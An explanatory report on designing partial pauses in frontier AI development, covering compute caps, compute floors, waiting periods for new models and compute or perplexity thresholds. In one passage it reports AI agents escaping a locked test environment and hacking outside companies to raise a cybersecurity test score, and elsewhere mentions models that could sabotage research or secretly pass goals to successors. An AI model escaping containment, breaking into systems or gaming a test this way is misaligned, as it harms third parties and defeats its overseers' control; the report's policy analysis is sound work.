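# Partial pauses in AI development: how to design them, and whether developers will support them

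## What a partial pause is and why developers now discuss one

A partial pause is a temporary stop to some kinds of AI development while others continue. For instance, a government might impose a one-year ban on training the most capable models but let everyone keep selling, using and studying the models that already exist. The idea chiefly concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train models at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Their models are general-purpose, so one system can write prose and software and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs did a single job, such as sorting mail.

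In November 2026, Anthropic began a small partial pause that applied only to itself. It delayed the first and most expensive stage of training for its next flagship model until January, by at least six weeks, but continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company said it would extend the delay if its security work had not progressed far enough by then.

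### What a partial pause is not

Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping any activity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the word to mean that developers take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, without halting training as such. A partial pause can be a way to pace development, since stopping one activity for a while may slow overall progress. But the choice of word is partly political. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the same essay announces the six-week delay, which is a partial pause under the definition above.

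A permanent ban has no planned end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals, at least one of which would unconditionally prohibit any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Some prohibitions fall between a ban and a pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date, so the prohibition would in effect be a permanent ban if the conditions were never met.

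A partial pause applies to even the most careful developer, whereas a safety requirement stops only the work that fails a test. Scholefield and her co-authors propose a safety requirement under which, above a certain amount of training computation, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of safety institutes could then halt development if it judged the risk unacceptable. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei's checkpoints would similarly require evidence of specific safety properties before a model that reaches a defined capability can advance.

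A safety-testing requirement is hard to distinguish from a partial pause if no developer can meet it. Scholefield and colleagues report that testing AI models is still an immature science, and that the UK's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. In that situation, a strict requirement would halt every frontier training run, and nobody could predict when the halt would end.

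A total pause would stop all AI development, from the largest training run to a doctoral student's experiment, even if people kept using finished systems. Lifland (2026) comes fairly close to asking for one in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

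### How developers make a model, and where a pause can bite

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output differs from the target. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

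In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, and picks up general abilities in the process. In post-training, developers train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that a program can mark, such as coding problems, until it follows instructions and behaves more or less as they want. Internal use by the company's own staff often starts before the public knows the model exists, and some staff use it to help build the next model. On release, customers get access too, usually over the internet, with the model running on the company's machines. Inference means running a trained model, whether for a customer or for one of the company's researchers, and it takes computing power every time.

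Until about 2025, most improvement came from larger models, more data and more computing power in initial training, or pre-training. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets a "reasoning" model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A pause on pre-training alone would leave both of these routes open. Progress that continues through activities or companies that a pause doesn't cover is usually called leakage.

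Companies can also release a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download. According to the same report, nobody can recall such an open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring. A pause that begins after publication therefore does little to control the copies.

Internal use also matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which help to build theirs. Amodei treats this as a spectrum. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the far end, which he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors with no human taking part or even understanding the result. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "We are not there yet",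 in a report quoted in Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026); in September Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. These statements seem to conflict, but the first fits the far end of the spectrum and the second fits its middle, though three months of progress may also account for some of the difference. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would keep a new model out of this work for 60 to 90 days, is an attempt to draw a line between the middle and the far end.

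Rule-makers also need a way to measure a model's size, and most use training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one actually performs per second and by the length of the training run in seconds. Using this kind of calculation, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros.

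Training compute is an attractive measure partly because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and partly because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, which an inspector can find and count. But as Scholefield and colleagues point out, the link to capability is only an observed regularity, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A threshold fixed in FLOP therefore lets through increasingly capable models every year unless somebody revises it.

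### Five ways to limit a pause

A designer can limit a pause by activity (which work stops), system (which models), company (whose work), time (when it starts and ends) and place (which jurisdictions). The pause covers a piece of work only if that work falls within all five limits.

Suppose the United States stopped, for one year, every pre-training run above 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory by companies that own more than a billion dollars' worth of chips. The pause would still allow a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a larger run by a start-up that rents its chips, a larger run in Abu Dhabi, post-training of any size, and any training after the year ended. Each limit on the pause's scope spares someone a burden and may win their support, but it also creates another way around the pause. The added support may not make up for the reduced effect.

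The best-known proposal for a partial pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is short and leaves much unsettled on these points. It appeared on 22 March 2023 and called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

| Limit | Terms of the 2023 letter | Left open |
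|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training of new, more powerful systems; other research and the use of existing products continue | Whether further training of GPT-4 itself counts once it makes GPT-4 more powerful |
| System | Anything "more powerful than GPT-4" | How to measure power |
| Company | All AI laboratories, in practice the few able to train such systems | Which companies are "key actors" |
| Time | At least six months | What must be true before training resumes |
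| Place | Worldwide by implication | What happens if a country refuses |

The letter was least clear about which systems the pause would cover. It set the limit by power, but nine days later the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave the target as models "larger than GPT-4" and then suggested a threshold in training compute. Power, size and training compute are different properties, and none would have been easy to apply to models close to the limit. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores, and in its own checks the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5% above its estimate for the original, so no outsider could have said with any confidence which side of the limit that model fell on.

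The time limit was also a weakness. The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols during the six months, but training could resume even if they had not finished. In its answers to questions, the institute conceded that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause was also meant to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if companies did not act quickly, but Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter did not describe how verification would work.

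### What followed the letter

No major developer paused. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead", though the debate had made the public more uneasy about AI and made it more acceptable to voice deep fears about it. In *The Pause Letter*, written for the institute after a year, Aguirre (2024) concluded that the companies had if anything sped up. Epoch AI's estimates support his conclusion over the longer run. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than twice as much as GPT-4, and xAI's later Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶, some 22 times as much as GPT-4.

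Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, in which the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. According to the post, most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would have no effect. A second objection was that chips would keep improving during the pause. When training resumed, companies would use the accumulated hardware all at once, and capability would jump suddenly instead of improving gradually. Gradual progress gives engineers more chance to find faults while systems are still fairly simple. A third objection was that the developers most worried about safety would be the most likely to comply, while China and less scrupulous rivals caught up.

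The first two objections conflict. If no company would have started a large run within the six months, the pause would not delay any runs, so there would be no jump to fear. The hardware objection is a serious one for longer pauses. The worry about rivals applies to a pause of any length, and the institute partly agreed with it. It believed that the companies would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and it hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

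Amodei also thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compared studying them to understand the dangers of later systems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are different, and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

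The letter's failure is weak evidence about whether a narrower pause would attract more support. The proposed pause already covered a narrow set of activities and systems, but it applied to every company in every country and included no monitoring or penalties. Its breadth across companies and countries, the lack of monitoring, the lack of penalties, and disagreement about the danger could each explain why the companies carried on.

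### Why the question returned in 2026

Two developments revived discussion of a pause, this time with frontier developers among those raising it. First, AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Second, OpenAI revealed in July that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported incidents of its own that month, and both companies stopped some of their training for a matter of weeks (Nolan, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that by the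 end of November more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a request for tools to slow frontier development if needed. By then, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also proposed common limits on how far developers may go, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

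## Choosing which activity to stop

A company builds a more capable model through several activities at once. Some staff prepare the next large training run, others look for better training methods or improve existing models, and many use the newest model as an assistant. If a pause stops one of these activities, the company can move people and chips to the others. Whoever designs the pause therefore needs to know how much each activity contributes to progress and how easily a company could make up for losing it.

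### Large training runs

The 2023 letter would have stopped large training runs. Such a pause delays new base models, the raw models that come out of pre-training, but affects customers little because they keep the models they already have. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI found in 2026 that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests.

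Such a pause still allows post-training and any experiment below the size limit, and the company decides what its staff work on. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability work. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But a limit on training runs wouldn't require other companies to do the same, and a less careful one could assign its staff to post-training instead.

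In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a stricter version that would build the limit into the hardware. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips would run existing models efficiently but restrict certain operations that training requires, so even an enormous number of them would be of little use for building a new model. They should also hamper post-training, since it too adjusts a model's weights. However, the ordinary chips already in data centres can train models until their owners retire them or somebody restricts their use.

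### Research into better methods

Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any pause that limits only the models a company may train. He was commenting on Davidmanheim's (2026) post about Pachocki's proposal for common limits, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the pause, he argues, and the company could use all of that progress when training resumed. If China stole those algorithms, the United States would probably end its pause quickly. He would rather limit AI research and development as a whole.

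Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, and that a pause stops large runs for two years. With the same chips, a company's first run after the pause would have four times the effective compute of its last run before it. If the company had also doubled its stock of chips each year, the factor would be sixteen. In the worst case, the company would jump at once to the capability it would have reached without a pause, as critics of the 2023 letter feared.

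Stopping the large runs would slow research, contrary to what the worst case assumes. Researchers could no longer check whether a method that works in a small experiment still works at full scale. Their AI assistants would also improve more slowly without new base models, and better assistants seem to account for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The objection is still a good one, but less unused progress would build up than if research had continued at full speed.

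Stopping all capability research would directly address the objection and leave companies free to serve customers, build products on existing models and study safety. But it would be hard to enforce, because researchers may need only a notebook and a few chips to develop a good idea, and inspectors can't easily tell work that makes a model more reliable from work that makes it more capable. Most proposals therefore limit something easier to observe.

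Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps, which limit the computing power a company may devote to AI development, followed by deployment lags, which are required delays between making a model and using it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, describes a cap on a company's total research and development compute, covering small experiments as well as the final training run. Below that hard maximum, a tax would rise with the amount used. A separate cap on each training run would serve as a backstop in case a company hid some of its total. The hard caps are meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model escaping control, while the tax is meant for gradual harms that society needs time to adapt to.

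*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence on how far a cap on compute would slow the search for better algorithms. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total compute and hardware speed used to develop each one. His analysis suggests that caps on compute would not be enough by themselves. But he also found that, among innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. If that trend continues, a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time. His catalogue covers only pre-training, so it doesn't show how a cap would affect post-training methods.

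Compute caps thus partly answer Stein-Perlman's objection, because they slow research that needs a lot of compute but not ideas that need little. Amodei, by contrast, prefers to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI. Stein-Perlman thinks this kind of rule is fundamentally mistaken.

### Compute floors

A regulator can also limit research indirectly, by requiring companies to use their chips for other things. This is the idea of a compute floor, a minimum share of a company's computing power that it must reserve for a named use. The best-developed version is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation from a group that forecasts AI progress. The group calls the proposals tentative and says it put them together in less than a week. It offers four options:

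1. Companies temporarily stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. This is a stopgap until the government has rules ready that allow some training.
2. Companies reserve, for example, 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish.
3. Companies use only older models to conduct or assist AI research, for example models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
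4. Companies stay below a maximum level of risk, for example a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

The government would work through these roughly in order from simplest to most difficult, but would choose only one of the compute floors and the age limit on models. The risk limit would let a company move quickly only if it had a strong argument that its work was safe, rather than naming an activity to stop, so it would depend entirely on the assessors' judgement.

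Under these floors, a company with 100,000 chips would have to use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for published safety research, leaving 5,000 for capability research, including all training. If it previously used half its chips for capability research, that work would lose nine-tenths of its computing power. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by about as much as spending another 5% of the company's compute on capability research. On that assumption, the company would have the equivalent of 10,000 chips for capability research, a fifth of what it had before.

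Progress would slow by a smaller factor than the compute for capability research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. The floors are also percentages, so the compute left for capability research would grow with the company's total. If the invented company doubled its chips every year, it would have 50,000 for capability research again after just over three years. This growth would at least be expensive, because for every twenty chips the company bought, fourteen would go to customers, five to safety and only one to capability research.

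If the customer floor rises to 100%, the policy becomes a pause, because the company must leave idle any chip that isn't serving a customer and so can't train anything. The group names two remaining gaps. Companies could generate and stockpile large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The pause would also stop safety experiments, which need chips too. The group would like to add a floor for safety research, but expects it to be hard to distinguish from capability research.

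Developers could also get around the floors through their customers. An outside firm could pay to run a developer's model, use it to write training examples or attempt practice problems, and sell the best results back to the developer. The chips would count as serving a customer while helping to train the developer's next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on anything they keep from customers' use, and would have auditors inside the companies check that they follow both rules.

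The group's modelling suggests that a fixed percentage would also cause most of its delay too early, while models were still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can do more useful work on safety. IFP, a think tank, proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Once a company passed that level, it would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

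### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's main proposal on recursive self-improvement would stop only one use of a new model. He proposes a waiting period as a form of speed limit, one of the five principles he wants in American legislation. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work, according to Diario TI. A qualified government agency could extend the period. During the wait, the company could still train and sell models, and its researchers could use the previous model as an assistant.

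Anthropic has adopted a 14-day pause for itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, explains that the pause applies after the company trains any model that advances the frontier, and that it rules out research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Reuters notes that the pause is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. He has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own pause, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

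A wait of 14 days doesn't delay the next model by 14 days, because research continues with the old assistant. An illustrative calculation shows the difference. Suppose that a new model makes research *m* times faster than the previous model did, and that the company must wait *w* days before using it. During the wait, researchers complete *w* days of work at the old speed. With the new model they would have finished the same work in *w*/*m* days. The wait therefore delays the next model by

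*w* − *w*/*m* = *w*(1 − 1/*m*) days.

If *m* is 1.5, the delay is one-third of the wait. Waits of 14, 60 and 90 days cost about 5, 20 and 30 days. Other values of *m* give quite different answers:

| Wait | Delay if *m* = 1.1 | Delay if *m* = 1.5 | Delay if *m* = 3 | Delay if *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 5 days | 9 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 5 days | 20 days | 40 days | 54 days |
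| 90 days | 8 days | 30 days | 60 days | 81 days |

These values of *m* are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the new model speeds up every part of the research equally, that research is what holds up the next model (and not, say, a shortage of chips for the training run), and that the company does not rearrange its work. A real company would rearrange its work. It could shorten the delay by doing the tasks that need little help from AI during the waiting period and saving the others for afterwards. It could also start using an unfinished version of the model before training officially ended, unless the rule forbade this.

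The delay grows with *m* but can never exceed the waiting period, so it is short if AI helps little with research and longer if each model speeds up research a great deal. The AI Futures Project sees this as an attraction of its similar nine-month rule, because people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have little reason to oppose it. The group expects the rule to allow faster progress among weaker models than compute floors would, and slower progress among stronger ones. The rule would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or secretly give its successor its own goals.

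The formula stops working if new models arrive faster than the waiting periods end, which may already be happening. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, a 90-day wait would always leave researchers about two models behind, which would set them back more than a single 30-day delay. Much depends on what counts as a new model, though. Amodei's proposed law would apply to a "much more capable" one, so a company that improved its models in small, frequent steps might never trigger the wait.

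### How much AI already speeds up development

The case for a waiting period is strongest if AI assistance is driving progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published evidence on this on 5 November 2026, after spending about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

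The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The Indian Express quotes METR's figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate of growth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with great uncertainty. It also found that people still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

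METR's factor of two can't be used as *m* in the calculation above, because *m* compares research speed with one new model to research speed with the model just before it. METR's figure compares Anthropic's overall rate of progress with its rate in an earlier period, during which several models were introduced and replaced and other things also changed.

Other estimates measure how much faster individual researchers work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the code was of similar quality and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that their most capable internal model multiplied their output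 by about 12. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

There are also reasons for caution about METR's main finding. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful to its conclusions, as Infobae reports, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

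If METR is even roughly right, a pause that doesn't cover the use of AI in research leaves out one of the main causes of recent acceleration. A waiting period addresses this cause only by delaying each new speedup, so Anthropic would keep the speedup it already gets from its existing models.

### Exempting safety research

Nearly every proposal lets safety research continue, because a company can't learn whether a new model is dangerous without using it. If the waiting period forbade all use, the company would learn little during it. But safety research is hard to define. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, and it also makes the model a better product and a better research assistant. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's 14-day rule lets the company itself decide which projects count as safety research.

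The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It proposes letting a company run whatever it likes on the chips reserved for safety, provided it publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would then mostly need to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

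If safety research must be published, a company may keep its best methods out of the experiments for fear of giving them away, and research on weaker systems is less useful. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask outside auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a minimum of perhaps 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it towards 25% once the arrangement seemed to work. The group also considers keeping the results private and having auditors estimate how much each project would improve the company's models.

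Publication does more to remove the private reward for cheating than to stop progress. If a published safety project happens to reveal a better training method, every developer can use it, including any that the pause doesn't cover. That may be tolerable with a floor of 5%, but at 25% the safety exemption could become a significant source of leakage.

A waiting period needs its own version of the exemption. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from its nine-month rule, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to evade. It also suggests combining the age limit with a minimum allocation of chips for published safety research, and forbidding safety research on any other chips. This would remove the temptation to label private capability work as safety work, but it would also stop honest researchers from doing safety work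 they couldn't publish.

### Internal use and public release

A broader rule would keep almost everyone inside the company from using a new model for any purpose. Reuters reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Such a delay slows research for the same reason a waiting period does, and it also gives a badly behaved model fewer chances to damage the company's systems. An auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a task counted as AI research, since nearly every task would be off limits. But the company would lose the model's help with ordinary work such as customer support and accounting, and it would still have to give some staff access for testing. The rule also wouldn't stop the next training run. An outside firm with access to the model could do the forbidden work for the company unless the rule covered contractors too.

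Andrew Hall has suggested the opposite, slowing only consumer releases. A LessWrong post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, sketches how developers might do this together. Each company would accept a minimum gap between its frontier releases. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling of 12 or 24 weeks, and the companies might use the time for outside testing. Minor updates wouldn't count. The post's best argument is that anyone can check a release date, whereas outsiders can't easily see how much compute a company uses for research.

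A delay before release gives testers time to find dangerous abilities, and gives defenders time to repair their software before criminals can use a new model to attack it. It may also reduce the United States' lead over China less than one would expect. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers so closely, partly by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, might stay much the same.

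But as ChinaTalk also points out, a release delay isn't pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. METR's findings support this objection. Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released, so a pause on releases alone would not have affected it. Such a pause also would not have prevented the attacks by OpenAI's agents in July, which began in an internal test. It could even speed up research slightly, since a company could run experiments on the chips it would otherwise use to serve its newest model to customers.

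## Deciding which systems and companies are covered

A company planning a training run needs to know in advance whether a pause covers that run. The 2023 letter set a limit on "power" without defining the term, so companies couldn't use it to tell. A workable rule specifies a measurable quantity and the value at which coverage begins. Rule-makers have five main quantities to choose from.

| What the line measures | Example of a line | When the developer knows which side it is on |
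|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | Before training |
| Log-perplexity | 0.70 on an agreed text | During training |
| Tested capability | Breaking into a simulated company network without help | After training, or at stops for testing along the way |
| Company size or spending | $500 million in yearly revenue | Before training |
| Breakout time | Two years' work away from a dangerous system | Never with certainty |

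Most designers of partial pauses want to limit capability. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Training compute and log-perplexity are proxies for capability, and developers can measure them earlier.

### Training compute

A rule of thumb gives the compute for pre-training a language model from two numbers that the developer chooses before the run starts:

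training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are, in effect, the model's weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits text into. For each token, each weight is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the rule includes only those weights, called active parameters.

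A model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would therefore need

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act would not stop a training run that used nine times that amount, but the developer would have to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

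The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that is much stricter. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The example run uses 90 times the limit. To comply with the same 30 trillion tokens, a developer could train a model with at most about 5.6 billion active parameters. The agreement would also forbid anyone from repeating the training of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 21 times the permitted compute.

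The two thresholds differ partly because they have different consequences. If a harmless model exceeds the EU's threshold, its developer does some unnecessary safety work, whereas exceeding MIRI's would end the project. But MIRI fears that setting the threshold too high could lead to human extinction, so it accepts many unnecessary prohibitions.

### How a compute threshold erodes

The rule of thumb leaves out post-training. If the developer of the example model used another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so it would then cover the model. The MIRI draft has a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Neither the law nor the draft counts the computing power a model uses to reason at length about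 a customer's question, which also makes it more capable.

Distillation can produce a capable model with less compute, keeping it below the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the example run and well below the EU's threshold. Lawmakers can write a special rule for such models. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. During a pause, distillation would probably help weaker companies catch up more than it would advance the frontier, since a student that only imitates its teacher seldom overtakes it by much.

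Better algorithms do advance the frontier. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training had halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, the compute needed falls by a factor of eight in two years, and shortly after that a developer could match the example model without crossing the EU's threshold. If the regulator lowered the threshold at the same rate, each reduction would cover more companies with smaller budgets. The MIRI draft would also restrict dangerous AI research, which should slow this algorithmic progress if inspectors can enforce the restrictions.

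METR found that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration, which points to the same weakness. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, therefore considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. If a company finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, the model's perplexity falls without any increase in training compute.

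### Pachocki's proposal for a limit on perplexity

To measure log-perplexity, a developer gives the model a text it has never seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. A perfect predictor would score 0.

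In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal scores on 22 November and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training a very good predictor on a huge body of data, and that the other techniques mainly draw it out. The test text was a fixed sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The abilities in the table below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the probabilities are conversions that assume natural logarithms.

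| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI says appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
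| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. But he did not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

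A developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during a training run and stop before reaching the limit. Perplexity also tracks general progress, whereas a hacking test would miss a sudden improvement in biology. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for limits under many pacing schemes. The evidence that particular scores bring particular abilities is weaker, because it comes from one company's models, which improved in many other ways as their scores fell. Pachocki also accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

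Pachocki concedes four weaknesses of perplexity, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses advances outside pre-training. A model that reasons step by step is far more capable than one that doesn't, but its perplexity is no lower. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

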